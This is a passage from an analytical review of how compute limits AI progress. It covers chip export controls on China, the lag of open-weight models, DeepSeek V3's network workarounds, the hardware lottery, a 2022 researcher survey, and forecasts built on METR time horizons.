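Policy has gone back and forth since. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips like the H200 to China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion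 of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped.

China's government caused part of the shortage by restricting imports of the H200 to make the country less dependent on US technology. In November, about 600,000 of these chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Measured by arithmetic speed, they equal about a third of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. The Singapore company Megaspeed, for example, served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues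 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule's stated aim is to hinder the training of advanced models. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so it's too early to look for an effect on released models.

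### How far behind the followers are

Most comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) uses the company's general capabilities index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. The most recent estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which takes the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December and finds when a closed model first reached those scores.

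| Source | What it measures | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capabilities, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capabilities, best Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General capabilities, best US open-weight model | 177 days |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. Epoch AI found that it widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging several years of models by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits models from a particular period.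 The lag also grows between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later, with no new release in between.

These lags are small considering the difference in spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods should be roughly 7 to 11 months behind, because that is how long the leaders take to increase their effective compute tenfold. Their training runs grow about 4.1-fold a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed by perhaps another three- to tenfold a year, so their effective compute grows between 12- and 41-fold a year. The cybersecurity gap nearly fits this estimate, but the general measures show about half the expected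 lag or less.

Having enough chips doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will be near the frontier. The best US open-weight model comes from Amazon, which designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls, yet the model is three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's.

### How DeepSeek fitted a model to weaker connections

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, which Nvidia made for China. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chip's weaknesses shaped the model. Inside a machine with eight GPUs, the H800's links carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

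During training, DeepSeek's engineers gave different layers to different groups of chips. They avoided splitting multiplications among chips because the slower links made exchanging partial results inefficient. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so they could also place whole experts on different chips.

This left the problem of getting each token to its experts. V3 sends every token to one shared expert and to eight of 256 others. If these 256 are spread across 64 GPUs in eight machines, a token might have to travel to all eight machines. In practice, a network card moves about 40 gigabytes a second between machines, while the links inside a machine still carry about 160 in each direction. The engineers therefore send a token only once to each machine that needs it, and the GPUs there pass it on over the faster links.

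They also changed V3 itself so that each token goes to experts on at most four machines, even if it would otherwise go to experts on a fifth. This halves the traffic compared with the worst case of eight machines, but the typical saving is probably smaller. If experts were chosen at random, a token would need 5.3 machines on average, and the limit would save about a quarter.

To hide the remaining delay, the software processes one batch of text while another batch's messages are in transit. However, this uses up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores for handling messages instead of arithmetic during training.

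The engineers also did much of the training with one-byte numbers instead of the usual two-byte ones, which halved the size of the messages that carry tokens to the experts. They couldn't afford to test every such change at full size, so they first tried this one on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. The switch reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs. Most of that saving comes from using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. This mixture-of-experts design is just as useful to companies with unrestricted chips, so most of the saving has little to do with export controls. The four-machine limit is much better evidence of a laboratory working around its hardware.

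The workarounds didn't remove the disadvantage. DeepSeek had designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster at just over 2,000. The network also limits how fast the model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical ceiling of 67 tokens a second for each user on ordinary connections between machines, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, in which 72 GPUs share fast links. No choice of experts could close a gap that large.

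### Copying, rented chips and stockpiles

A laboratory that follows others can skip many of their failed experiments. Epoch AI mentions a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish as much as DeepSeek does, so the spread of ideas doesn't necessarily help followers catch up.

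Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, favours labs that are behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Denain and Wu report that MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

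It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would make up for part of a tenfold compute gap. A saving of that size is about enough to explain the short lags. Four months of progress at the leaders' pace corresponds to a 2.3- to 3.5-fold gap in effective compute, so followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need to make up the remaining factor of three or four.

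The companies may also have more chips than expected under the rules. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports the research firm's estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. By comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the estimate is even roughly right, the performance of Chinese models is poor evidence of what a laboratory can do without good chips.

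It affects the spending comparison less. MiniMax rents all of its research and development compute and Z.ai rents most of it, so their accounts include the cost of these chips wherever they are. For these two companies the compute gap is real, even if the export controls didn't cause all of it. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models are among the strongest Chinese ones, haven't published comparable accounts.

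Stockpiles delay the effect of any ban but don't prevent it. A company can use chips it already owns for years, but if the world's compute triples every year, a fixed stock falls to a ninth of its original share in two years. This gives some reason to expect the gap between US and Chinese AI to widen later, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said it may already be widening. Raschka's figure of about three months doesn't show this yet, though the leading laboratories may have stronger models they haven't released.

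A tenfold shortage of compute seems to delay a laboratory by months rather than years, as long as it can learn from the leaders. This doesn't show how it would do without them, because Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models with far more compute than their followers had. Methods that laboratories with less compute found first, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention cache, would be a fairer test of what such laboratories can discover, but there are fewer of them.

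### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea sometimes succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her oldest case is the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. Nobody could make its parts precisely enough, and engineers reinvented its main principles for electronic computers a century later.

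Neural networks are the more important case. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard method for training them, by the 1980s, and used it to recognise handwritten digits in 1989. But processors then carried out instructions largely one after another, which is a slow way to multiply large tables of numbers. Neural networks became the leading method for image recognition only around 2012, when researchers ran them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. Hooker compares two experiments. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

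Hooker thinks the same thing could be happening to other ideas now. One of her examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from 2017 meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. Some of its operations run badly on GPUs and TPUs, so testing it at scale is expensive.

### What breaks when software moves to another chip

Most researchers never write code for a particular chip. They use a framework such as PyTorch, a library of ready-made functions whose developers write the low-level code. An unusual idea may need functions that nobody has made fast, or that don't work on the researcher's chips.

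Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured this problem in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They ran roughly 60 functions, both popular and rarely used, from each of three frameworks on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed partly or completely. On GPUs, 22% of the functions from TensorFlow, Google's older framework, failed.

Functions that worked could still be very slow. When the researchers moved PyTorch functions from a GPU to a TPU, 81% of them took more than ten times as long. But 92% of functions in JAX, a framework that Google developed with TPUs in mind, were faster on the TPU.

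These results show that changing chips was difficult in 2023, but they don't measure how many good ideas researchers gave up because of it. A rare function may fail without affecting anyone's project. Timing functions one at a time probably also makes TPUs look slower than they are, since their software gains much of its speed by combining many operations into one program.

### Does the hardware choose the winners?

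We know about Hooker's historical cases because the ideas eventually succeeded. Ideas that never got suitable hardware leave little trace, and so do bad ideas that better hardware would not have saved. We therefore can't work out how often hardware determines an idea's success by counting famous delays.

Suitable hardware often arrives after an idea has succeeded, which is the reverse of the order the hardware lottery implies. Google began work on the TPU after neural networks had proved their value on GPUs. Nvidia added circuits for multiplying small matrices in 2017, when deep learning was already a large market. In both cases the hardware was partly a result of the idea's success, and it then made the idea cheaper to run. This is a milder form of the lottery, in which an early lead can grow even if it began on merit.

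The Transformer is a good test because it suits GPUs much better than its predecessor, the LSTM, which has to read text one token at a time. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer also needed far fewer arithmetic operations than the LSTM to perform equally well. Its fit with GPUs was therefore probably not the only reason it succeeded, and it probably would have won on a chip that suited both designs. The hardware lottery could still have had an indirect effect, since researchers have spent many more years improving the design that ran well.

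Researchers can also change their ideas to fit the chips. State-space models read text with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. A Transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. But updating a memory step by step makes poor use of a GPU. An Nvidia A100 does up to 312 trillion operations a second in its matrix-multiplication circuits and only 19.5 trillion in its ordinary ones. When arithmetic is the limit, a method that can't use the matrix circuits must therefore need 16 times fewer operations to run as fast as one that can.

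For Mamba (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao wrote special GPU code that keeps the model's memory in the chip's fast storage. For Mamba-2 (2024), they simplified the rule by which the memory fades, so that most of the calculation became matrix multiplication. This made the model somewhat less flexible, but it suited GPUs better. The core of the model ran two to eight times as fast, and they could give it a much larger memory. Zhao and colleagues mention Mamba-2 as a possible alternative to the Transformer's attention for very long texts.

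DeepSeek's paper also describes LogFMT, a new number format that stores numbers on a logarithmic scale. DeepSeek's engineers tested it on models of about 7 billion weights, and training was more accurate than with standard formats of the same length. They decided not to use it because current GPUs calculate logarithms too slowly and the conversion could add an overhead of 50 to 100%. This is unusually direct evidence for Hooker's claim, because the people who dropped the idea explain that the chip was the reason. Another of their methods, used in V3, scales one-byte numbers in small groups. This is awkward on the H800, but Nvidia's next generation of GPUs has circuits for something very similar.

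### Now that AI writes code for chips

Many of the failures that Mince and colleagues counted happened because nobody had written the necessary code. AI now writes such code well, as OpenAI found with Jalapeño. A researcher with an unusual idea no longer needs to wait for a framework's developers to take an interest in it, or to find one of the few people who can write fast GPU code.

Better code can't add circuits to a chip, so LogFMT would still need faster logarithms, and an idea that avoids matrix multiplication would still face a 16-fold handicap on an A100. AI may also help by finding an equivalent calculation that suits the chip, as Gu and Dao did by hand, but some ideas won't have one. Repeating the 2023 study with AI agents that fill in the missing functions would show how much of the problem was due to software.

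The same ability could change the first comparison. Nvidia's chips are hard to give up partly because a Chinese laboratory that switches to domestic chips has to replace low-level software that took years to write. If AI can rewrite that software in weeks, the effect of export controls will depend more on how many chips China can make and how good they are.

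## What researchers and forecasters say about hardware

Most AI researchers surveyed in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought that a shortage of skilled people held back their work more than a shortage of chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran the survey and published the results in a 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analyse the same survey in *Resource Democratization*, and found no earlier study that had asked AI researchers directly what limited their work.

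The team found email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences while at US institutions, and for 3,894 people in industry. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from fewer than 2% of the people on the list. Of those who finished, 67% worked at universities, 29% at companies and 3% in government.

| Question | People | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
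| Very or extremely important to the success of your most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| Your first spending priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

The researchers surveyed ranked compute first among explanations for the field's past progress, but far behind talent as a factor in their own projects. Both answers can be right if a few very large projects produced much of the progress while most researchers worked on small ones. Respondents expected better algorithms to matter most over the next decade, and 53% strongly agreed that these would drive progress, while 31% strongly agreed that they had done so in the past decade.

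### Why people may misjudge what limits them

Researchers choose projects that fit the hardware they have. A doctoral student with four GPUs doesn't plan an experiment that needs 4,000, and so never has to reject one. In the survey, 43% said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the past two years, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so limited compute apparently also affected a lot of the research that went ahead.

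The question about people's most significant project has a similar weakness, since it leaves out everything they couldn't attempt. It also measures what was important rather than what was a bottleneck, and the two differ because a project can depend completely on its GPUs and still gain nothing from having twice as many.

Some other surveys came closer to asking about bottlenecks. Gelles and colleagues cite one from 2019 by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least 50%. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked how much today's AI would differ if the past supply of compute, data, researchers, funding or algorithms had been different. The answers to both surveys' questions are guesses, because nobody has experienced unlimited compute or a history with fewer chips.

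### Universities and companies

University researchers had spent much less money than company researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but reported about as many GPU-hours. An hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on the best data-centre chip, so similar totals can represent very different amounts of compute. Spending is also an unreliable measure, because academics whose university had already paid for a machine might have put its cost at zero. About 82% of the academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of the company researchers.

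The clearest difference was that academics were more likely than company researchers to say their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. But the two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would hold back their future work. Perhaps academics expected to keep choosing topics that suited the compute they had, which company researchers whose job is to train large models can't do.

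Heavy users of compute worried more than light users and were more likely to spend extra money on it. The leading laboratories are the heaviest users of all, but only 120 people from industry completed the survey, and many of them probably worked at other companies. The results are reasonable evidence about a typical American AI researcher in 2022, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory that now spends billions of dollars a year on chips.

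### Compute in the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its forecasts on a model that explicitly includes hardware. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model sets a level of effective compute at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Either more chips or better algorithms can help AI reach that level sooner.

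Suppose the threshold is 100 times today's level. If training compute grows 4.1-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, AI reaches it in 22 months. If training compute stops growing but methods keep improving at the same rate, it takes just over four years.

In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert that guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

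The update forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
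| Extend the productivity gains that engineers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend trends from a period when compute was growing quickly, which implicitly assumes that this growth will continue. The last method models how automation feeds back into progress. It gives a later date when its runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

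In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion about hardware from the same evidence. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but allows for a bottleneck later. The formula from the economic models supports this. With compute weighted at two thirds and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could speed up research only 1.5-fold, less than the 1.7-fold increase that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI. With an elasticity of 0.71, the maximum is 2.8-fold, so research could have sped up this much and still be fairly close to its limit.

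In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts include the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

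Members of the AI Futures Project also think restricting compute would slow research considerably. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would reduce that compute to less than a quarter of its original amount. If the company's total compute tripled every year, its compute for capabilities research would return to the original amount after about 16 months.

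CSET had warned in 2023 against treating compute as an all-purpose way to influence AI progress. That warning is compatible with Larsen and Dean's view, because they want to slow a handful of very heavy users of compute, while CSET was considering how governments could support or restrict a whole field.

### A thousandfold target for 2035

*AI+HW 2035* sets out what 30 researchers from universities and companies, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and OpenAI, want hardware and AI to achieve together. Their main target is to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. They want to measure efficiency as "intelligence per joule", the useful capability or work a system delivers for the energy it uses.

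At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 16-bit speed per watt would rise roughly 80-fold in ten years, so a 1,000-fold gain would require another factor of 12 or 13 from other improvements. Chen and colleagues hope to get much of that additional factor by stacking memory and processors in three dimensions, calculating inside the memory, and designing models and chips together.

But if better algorithms count in full, the target looks modest. Even at threefold a year, the low end of the estimates, better training methods would deliver a thousandfold gain in a little over six years without any new hardware. The target is therefore hard to judge without knowing which tasks, models and starting point the measurement should use. Experts, many of them chip designers, also chose it as a goal, so it is weak evidence of how fast they expect efficiency to improve.

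### How METR measures progress

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system should succeed half the time.

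METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than they do.

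In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon, the length of the tasks AI models can complete, had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months), which means task length grows about tenfold a year. The best public models have reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

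The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which has not been tested.

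Equal steps on METR's scale aren't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The uneven difficulty can't explain the recent acceleration, because the leading models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025. If anything, it makes earlier progress look faster than it was.

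A larger problem is that the results may not fully carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models complete inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's figure. By the OpenAI ratio, an estimate of eight hours would mean about 15 minutes of real work. Naam compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from general capability scores, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. But METR also finds that AI does worse on messier tasks, and in its November tests models were still weak at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

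### Has hardware slowed progress, as people predicted?

CSET wrote in *How important is compute to the future of AI* (2023) that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. That seems to have been right. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the compute used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year, while average growth since 2010 has been about 4.1-fold a year. These figures cover different sets of models, but the difference is large. AI's abilities kept improving quickly despite the apparent slowdown.

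*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold annual growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches 50%, it can only double before the company needs more hardware. METR's November figure shows that the slowdown hadn't arrived by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

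Progress has also surprised forecasters who extended the trend. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to the original forecast, although the harder tasks make the two numbers difficult to compare.

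METR's trend refutes the idea that a shortage of hardware had already slowed AI's progress on checkable software tasks by November 2026. It doesn't show that hardware was plentiful, since progress might have been faster with more chips. It also doesn't contradict Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which concerns the growth of compute over the coming decade.

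By Epoch AI's count, additions to the world's compute have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. Task length has nevertheless grown faster, possibly in part because the leading laboratories have taken a larger share of the world's chips. The memory shortage of 2026 may take time to affect test results, because companies trained this year's models on chips they had already installed.

The effect of slower growth in training compute can be estimated roughly by assuming that task length depends on effective compute, with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and methods improving three- to tenfold a year. If training compute grew only twofold a year, the doubling time for task length would rise from 3.6 months to between 4.5 and 5 months. If training compute stopped growing, the doubling time would rise to between 6 and 8 months, around the rate METR measured before 2024. The effect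 would be larger if better methods need growing compute to deliver their full benefit, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. It would be smaller if AI systems doing research found new methods faster than people have.
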